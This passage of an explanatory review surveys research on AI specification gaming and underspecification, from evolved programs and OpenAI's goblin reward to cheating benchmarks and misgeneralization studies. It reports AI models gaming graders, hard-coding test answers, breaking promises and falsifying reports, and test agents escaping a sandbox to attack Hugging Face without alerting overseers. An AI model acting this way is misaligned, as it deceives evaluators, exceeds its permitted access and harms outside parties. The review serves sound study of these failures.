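Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and fast mutants could survive by not copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, but programs evolved that used their speed-up at random, only some of the time, so they sometimes passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed in the normal environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors. Someone experienced in setting exams could have warned against reusing the same test inputs, but the random strategy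 would have been much harder to foresee.

A fault can also lie in what a grader has learned to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

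The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in training without those instructions. OpenAI believes that reusing the models' own answers as training examples reinforced the effect. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool telling GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

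A more varied panel of judges would probably not have caught this pattern by rating one answer at a time, because a single mention of a goblin can be harmless or even charming, and the pattern shows up only across many answers. Users helped expose it, but only after the model was released. Their complaints about an overfamiliar tone led OpenAI to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check.

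In the most serious case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running under reduced safeguards, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board during the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that many of the agents had tasks that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

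Most agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the grader to also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognized that the attack was unrelated to their assignment and that none alerted OpenAI, though some refused to take part.

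The agents exploited unknown software flaws that no reviewer could have listed in advance. But the test also lacked a safe way to give up on an impossible task. That was as much an overlooked consideration as a fault in the grader, and a teacher could plausibly have pointed it out. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

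An OpenAI team saw early signs of the problem in late May, when it noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of either observation. Since the problem had already been noticed, a more diverse team would have helped only if its observations had reached people with the authority to stop the tests.

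### Fooled judges

The robotic claw that hovered between the camera and the object is the standard example of a system that fooled a human judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* presents it as a limit of training on human feedback, since the result can only be as good as the judges' sense of what looks correct. The instructions judges receive may make this worse. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper on this method, people judging several other simulated robots had instructions to choose the clip in which better things happened and to consider only events they actually saw. This probably makes judgments more consistent, but judges who follow such instructions must ignore any suspicion about what the camera cannot show.

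A photographer, or someone who had operated machinery by video, might have asked for a second camera before training began. A demographically varied group of judges would have included someone with that experience only by chance.

Users of today's agents often have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. In five of METR's 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in their logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. A reviewer with the logs and time to read them would have been more useful here than one with an unusual perspective.

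### What collections cannot give

None of these collections counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the 6.0 percent of reports labeled "reward hacking" is a share of complaints, not of agent sessions. Growth in a collection is also not reliable evidence that cases are becoming more common, because publicity can bring in more reports. According to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's list received a number of new submissions after it attracted attention.

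Collections also tend to miss failed attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers. Anthropic documented two successes and 16 failures, but a list of successful exploits would have included only the two successes. User reports miss successful deception, because people whom an agent has fooled do not know they have anything to report. Fooled judges are therefore probably the most undercounted of these causes.

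Searching a fixed set of records avoids much of this bias. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. In the public part of the data, it found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent of sessions, and severe cases of overstated success in 1.8 percent. These figures describe ordinary use better than anecdotes do. They cannot be used to rank the models because, as Transluce warns, each model's sessions were a different, non-random sample. Controlled tests are better for comparing models because they give every model the same tasks.

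Outsiders have difficulty establishing the causes of these cases. OpenAI could explain the goblins because it had the rewards and the training data. Even with access to the agents' written reasoning, investigators gave different explanations for the Hugging Face break-in. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's conclusion has a weakness. The records were so long that its team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

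OpenAI later tested one possible cause. When it gave a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold. This experiment is stronger evidence than a description of the incident, although it changed the instructions and software together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data.

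The lack of a comparison group matters most for the question of diverse viewpoints. The collections mainly describe what systems did and seldom record who reviewed the specification beforehand, so researchers cannot use them to compare mixed teams with uniform ones. They would also miss many of both teams' successes, because a loophole closed before training never becomes an incident. Researchers could instead give the original specifications, without the outcomes, to mixed and uniform groups and count the exploits each group predicts. They would need new or obscure cases, since many reviewers already know about the boat and the claw.

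## Controlled tests of how often AI models game their tasks

In a controlled test of specification gaming, testers give different AI models the same task with the same loophole and count how often each model uses it. They also need a measure of the intended result, hidden from the models, and a rule for deciding which runs count as exploits.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical case in which a model receives a 50-megabyte service log and must list the entries that meet certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight commands. A nearby folder contains a file of precomputed answers, but the instructions do not mention the file. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it and copied the answers in two commands. A grader the model could not access recomputed the answers and marked the output correct, while a program that checks the model's command log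 recorded an exploit.

The instructions had not forbidden o3 to open the file. NIST argues that when a test is meant to measure ability, a solution that violates the evaluator's intent is a problem even if no instruction forbids it. The test may then be measuring something else, and accepting the solution penalizes models that keep to the spirit of the task. Someone must therefore decide what the intent was, since a manager who only wanted a bug fixed might be pleased with a solution the model had looked up. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software repairs. Cursor judged that 63 percent of the successful repairs came from retrieving a known solution.

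### Ways to count exploits

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most such judgments by using coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so every pass is a cheat. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. However, the benchmark covers only situations in which a model has no honest way to succeed.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately built loopholes into text games such as Wordle. Models play with access to a set of files, which may include the solution, game code with a bug, or the opponent's instructions. Software flags a hack as soon as a model reads the solution or exploits the bug. Hacks can therefore be counted automatically, but the count includes models that open the solution and never use it.

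*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect gaming on programming tasks: tests hidden from the model, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was very good at catching unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

*SpecBench* relies on hidden tests alone. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. For a database, the visible tests check features such as joining tables and grouping rows separately, while the hidden tests combine them in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 43 to 48 percentage points worse on the hidden ones. Some failures were blatant gaming, such as a 2,900-line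 "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. But a gap also appears when an agent honestly builds each feature and fails to make them work together, which most programmers would call a bug.

A hidden measure can also give credit by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text for language models. In one world, the hidden measure rewards an agent for not resisting interruption. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

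The text version of the boat race shows another difficulty, which is that poor play and missing information can look like gaming. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile, much as simpler agents had done. This was a poor way to collect points, averaging 9.4 points of visible reward against 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. The models saw only the grid and the available moves, with no statement of the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this is still far below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without the hint, but missing information clearly caused part of the weaker model's failure.

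Percentages from different tests are therefore hard to compare. Roth and colleagues, for example, count a series of games as hacked if the model hacks in any one of them. A model that hacked in 5 percent of games, independently each time, would have about 14 percent of its three-game series counted as hacked.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner assembled an unusually varied set of tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*.

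| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then send them a link for rating the service | Withholding the link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Complete several written tasks, one of which is an empty file | Inventing an answer for the missing task |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
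| Sales | Record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter | Reaching the quota, which is possible only with invalid sales |
| Coding, easy | Write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Coding, hard | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, answers | Answer a question after learning that the grader favors a particular wrong answer | Choosing the wrong answer |
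| Multiple choice, actions | Choose between an undesirable action with a high reward and an acceptable one without it | Choosing the undesirable action |

Every leading model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Some settings are less clear than others about what people want, and a model that learns which answer the grader favors could take this as a hint about what the user is asking for. But the paper notes that most settings had at least one model that rarely gamed, which suggests that models could recognize the intended behavior.

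The scoring also has a small upward bias in the customer service and email settings, where the exploit rate is the difference between two rates and negative differences count as zero. Suppose a model withholds the link from 20 percent of rude customers and 20 percent of friendly ones. Its exploit rate should be zero, but with 100 conversations of each kind, the measured rate would average about 2 percent by chance.

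The main finding is that models gamed their tasks more often after reasoning training. This training uses reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and code, to teach a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after such training. The later model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. (An increase of 170 percent would turn a rate of 10 percent into 27 percent.) The smallest increase was in the OLMo 3 pair, whose starting model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two reinforcement-trained models.

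Exploit rates rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger rise in coding fits the idea that models learn to game tasks from coding problems with automatic graders, although the paper's experiments could not distinguish this from a general effect of learning to reason. Some of the increase also reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes failed in the data-entry setting before they had a chance to game the task.

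Thaman's benchmark also suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. Among 13 models, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training but afterwards learned mainly from examples, and its rate was 0.6 percent (0.1 to 2.6).

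Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that came after their initial training. The ratio of about 23 to 1 is also a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. One of Nishimura-Gasparian's pairs also starts from DeepSeek-V3, and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, gamed only 56 percent more. Thaman reports similar gaps in all four families of tasks, but that breakdown deserves less weight than the total. Each family has 10 instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7 percent of the steps, and a family rate of 0.4 percent must involve additional runs or some form of weighting.

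Researchers can isolate the effect better if they train the models themselves. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in their text worlds. Visible reward rose, but hidden performance did not improve and in some cases got worse. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the safe one. The larger models had the same problem.

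This experiment shows that training on a flawed reward can strengthen gaming of that reward, but not that gaming spreads to other tasks. The four model pairs provide some evidence that it does. Their training included mathematics and coding problems, yet gaming also increased in at least four of the five non-coding settings. Some of the models had broader training, so these settings may not have been entirely unfamiliar.

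Letting a trained model reason for longer has a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. For every model, more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one setting. Each of the two Claude models had its highest gaming rate, or tied its highest, with no reasoning. Longer reasoning may help a model find an exploit, but it also gives it more chance to reject the exploit.

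The same paper reports the effects of two changes to the instructions. Offering a way out of impossible tasks sharply reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and from xAI, the maker of Grok, but did not reduce it overall among the other models. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but had much less effect on coding. Outside a laboratory, few people could write such an instruction, because they would have to know the exploit in advance.

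### Harder tasks and easier exploits

Models game their tasks more often when the tasks are harder to solve honestly. Thaman made difficult versions of the benchmark's tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. The median number of commands in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models.

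Roth and colleagues likewise found more hacking when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. This pattern would not appear in a test where the model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones.

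In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Thaman found that exploits jumped once tasks formed chains of five steps. That result is less certain because each model ran only five chains at each length, so the average rate of 8.1 percent corresponds to about five chains out of 65.

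Thaman made exploits harder by restricting access to files, verifying each step and protecting the grading software, and the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed almost as many tasks as before, so most models had not needed the exploits to succeed.

### What outside evaluators have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the test software for answers. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

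Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. In one case, a configuration mistake had left a test with no honest solution, as was also true of the task that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

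Models can cheat often enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the runs with cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model on the same test software. Rogero also cites METR's report on February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to game about 80 percent of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode task set.

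Some newer models cheat much less often on a test of more ordinary work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 reports, the rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

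The contrast with MirrorCode is not evidence of a trend, because both the models and the tasks differ. A low average can also hide frequent cheating in particular scenarios. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check individual scenarios.

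### Whether more capable models game more

*ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheat more, *SpecBench* found smaller gaps for stronger models, and AISI found no clear trend. The results differ partly because the tests count different things. *SpecBench* also counts failures of skill, which are less common in stronger models. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work always fails, so greater skill can raise a model's score only by helping it cheat.

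Even under a single counting rule, greater capability can raise or lower the exploit rate. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also complete more tasks without them. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the tasks are for that model. A fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve, so its exploit rate could fall even if the newest models still game tasks at the limit of their ability.

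Differences in training probably matter more than capability. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but their exploit rates were zero and 11.8 percent. The exceptions to the general trend are also grouped by company. According to Rogero, Claude models did not fit the upward pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, and GPT models did not fit a similar pattern in Cursor's tests. Gaming can become more or less common between versions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In Thaman's tests, the exploit rate fell from 3.9 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

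The results from Roth and colleagues also give little support to a simple link between capability and hacking. Across 12 models, average hack rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between a model's hack rate and its rate of honest wins is about 0.3 and drops below 0.1 without the model that won least. The ranking also depends on the loophole. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs and opened the hidden solution in 10 percent, while the figures for o3 were zero and 29 percent. A benchmark with only one kind of loophole could therefore rank either model above the other.

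### Good behavior that depends on the grader

A model may have a low exploit rate because it has learned to do what people intend, or because it has learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards and infers that a test for cheating rewards honesty. Both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these explanations by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader values finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. A model that mainly follows its developer should be more honest after the first set of documents, and one that mainly follows the grader should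 be more honest after the second. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. In one run that used this simpler method, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and sided with the user.

The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved during its capability training, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its work without it. A version from late in training broke the promise in 87 percent of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap also widened during training in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

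Training also strengthened the grader's influence on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. This held on average across 14 evaluations, though the increase was clear in some and uncertain in others. The relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. Højmark and colleagues credit Schoen and Nitishinskaya with the earlier finding that the model's explicit reasoning about graders increased during the same training.

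Models do not always write such reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. It showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

The experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it thinks the grader wants, which an ordinary count of exploits would not reveal. But none of this establishes that GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate depends on its beliefs about graders. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and training on invented documents can have side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior partly reassuring because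 it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

### From tests to ordinary use

These exploit rates apply only to tasks that have a loophole. If one ordinary task in 50 had a loophole and a model used it 10 percent of the time, the model would game 0.2 percent of its tasks. Nobody knows what proportion of ordinary tasks have loopholes. Testers can also plant only the loopholes they think of, whereas many of the best-known cases of gaming surprised the people who designed the task.

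Most of the tests are shorter and simpler than the work people now give to agents. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left out long coding projects and computer-use tasks, and Thaman stopped each task after 15 minutes and allowed no internet access. Results also depend on the surrounding software and instructions. In OpenAI's hacking test, ChatGPT's usual setup greatly reduced attacks. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw very few explicit remarks to that effect, but they could read only part of most models' reasoning.

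None of these studies varied who wrote the task, so they cannot show whether diverse groups write specifications that are harder to game. A study that tested this would need to hide the measure from the groups and have someone independent of them decide what counts as an exploit. That decision is open to dispute. The models in AISI's tests often described actions as permissible that AISI had classed as cheating, and human reviewers with different backgrounds might also disagree about some of those cases.

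## Experiments on underspecification in trained models and written rules

Researchers look for underspecification by building several models that pass the same checks equally well, then finding situations in which those models behave differently. Counting exploits does not reveal underspecification, because a model can pass every check without exploiting any of them and still have learned something its developers did not want.

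### Identical training, different models

The 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues became a model for later experiments on underspecification. Its simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days an infected person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, or if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. But the first pair implies that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, compared with less than 5 percent for the second. A program that fits the early data returns one such pair, depending on the arbitrary values from which it starts its search. An estimate of how long patients stay infectious would help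 identify the right pair, whereas more case counts from the same weeks would not.

A neural network has too many adjustable numbers for anyone to list all the solutions that fit its data, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled solutions by training the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on held-out examples, then gave each copy a stress test. They counted differences on that test as evidence of underspecification only if they were large, hard to predict from the scores on held-out examples, and too consistent to be luck. For example, fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

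Two of the tests used medical models meant for clinics. One model detects eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The test compared ten copies of it that differed only in the random starting values of their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test images, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed on the new one. Two clinics with that camera could therefore get noticeably different results from copies that had seemed interchangeable.

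The evidence from the other medical model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 11 percent of the time.

For language, the team trained BERT, a Google language model, five times from scratch and then adapted each version to each task 20 times, giving 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", to see whether a model linked professions to gender. On the ordinary test, every model's ratings had a correlation with human ratings of between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the models'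 gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of different types. In both tasks, ordinary performance was only weakly related to how much a copy used gender. Developers could therefore have picked a less stereotyped copy with little loss of accuracy if they had tested for stereotypes.

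### A detector that could recognize the hospital

Comparing copies of a model does not help when the training data push all of them toward the same mistake. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health, and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana University's network.

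AUC measures a detector's performance as the probability that it gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The higher figure is due in large part to the difference between the hospitals. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore have scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule is useless, the detector scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The images contained enough information to identify the hospital, since a separate network trained to do so was right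 for more than 99.9 percent of images from each. That network relied partly on the labels that mark left and right on an X-ray.

Zech and colleagues tested whether detectors use this information by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the detector did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the detector did better on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

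The hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, as the surgeons' ink marks did in the skin-cancer example, so this is closer to a flaw in the data than to underspecification. Balancing the data removed the advantage of relying on the hospital, but somebody first had to suspect that the hospital mattered. The most informative comparison, with the rule based on the hospital alone, was added late, after outside review of the analysis.

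### Goals that training does not separate

In the coin experiment, moving the coin separates the goal of getting it from the goal of running to the right. Counting how often an agent gets the coin is still a poor test, because an agent running to the right often hits it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the first agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

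The 100,000 levels varied in obstacles and layout, which made the agent skillful but did not teach it which goal to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of goal.

The same paper describes a case with no obviously correct answer. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and the experimenters then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. That was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and neither the reward nor the training mazes specified which.

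Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other kinds of systems. In one game, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

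In another case, the researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues in which it evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the two unknown values. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, which covered this case, but Gopher followed the pattern in the examples, which were all consistent with always asking a question first. Shah and colleagues also include InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. It was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it behaved as if the goal were to be informative even when that was harmful.

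More recently, Højmark and colleagues found that the language model o3 followed its grader's preferences more closely as its training went on. This could be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because some of the training rewards may themselves have favored unwanted behavior.

### Training models to disagree

Changing the random seed samples only a few of the possible solutions, and all the copies may learn the easiest one. Two methods from 2022 are designed to find other solutions.

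Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain their method with a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A model could label every training picture correctly by recognizing either the animal or the background. The first stage of the method trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which must label the training pictures correctly. The network also trains on unlabeled pictures from the setting where people will use it, including some cows on sand. On those pictures, training pushes the heads toward statistically independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same features. If half the unlabeled pictures show cows, two independent heads should agree about half the time.

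In the second stage, the program ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads disagree on them, and a person labels the top few. The program then keeps the head that got the most of them right. One labeled picture of a cow on sand can be enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training data appeared against water and every land bird against land. On the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst, their method reached 82.4 percent accuracy. Training two ordinary networks separately and choosing between them in the same way gave only 36.0 percent, presumably because both had learned the background. In another comparison on these photographs, their method did better with four labels from the new setting than two retraining methods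 did with 128.

Some training data fit more than two rules. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) made images from four tiles showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to predict the label. An ordinary model learned only the handwritten digit, the easiest tile, and did no better than guessing when the label depended on any of the others.

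To find the other readings, Teney and colleagues trained several models together under two constraints. The first penalized overlap between the models' input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the penalty makes the models respond to different things. Used alone, it mostly produced models that relied on a few isolated pixels. The second constraint therefore limited each model to the kinds of variation found in a large set of unlabeled images. With eight models and a final round of training without the constraints, the best model for each tile averaged 84.8 percent accuracy, close to the 85.5 percent for models trained directly on each tile.

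This figure assumes somebody already knows which model to use for which tile. The right choice can't be determined from the training labels, because all four readings fit them. Teney and colleagues list several sources of the missing information, such as labeled examples from the new setting, experts who inspect what each model relies on, and rules specific to the task. For example, ignoring color may help a model recognize birds in unusual places but would be a bad choice for traffic signs.

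They found the same problem with models that detect tumors in real tissue slides from several hospitals. Scores on slides from the training hospitals did not predict which model would do best elsewhere, and the best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for another. Labeling 1 percent of a new hospital's slides, fewer than 1,000, was enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

Unrewarded levels cannot show which goal is right. The alternative agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, received no reward information there, and still went back for the coin. Its preference for the coin must have come from the method's designers, who built it in beforehand, and that preference might be wrong for another task.

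### Prompts that leave requirements out

Developers who build a product on a language model usually specify its behavior in a written prompt. A prompt for a travel adviser might describe the tone and forbid the model to take bookings, but contain no instructions on visas or bad weather. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how models handle such unstated requirements in three tasks: advising travelers, explaining code and writing product descriptions.

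A language model proposed requirements for each task by studying existing prompts, imagining failures and analyzing weak answers. Three people then marked the ones they considered important, and the researchers kept 20 per task, each chosen by at least one person. Every test prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checks recorded whether the answers met all of them.

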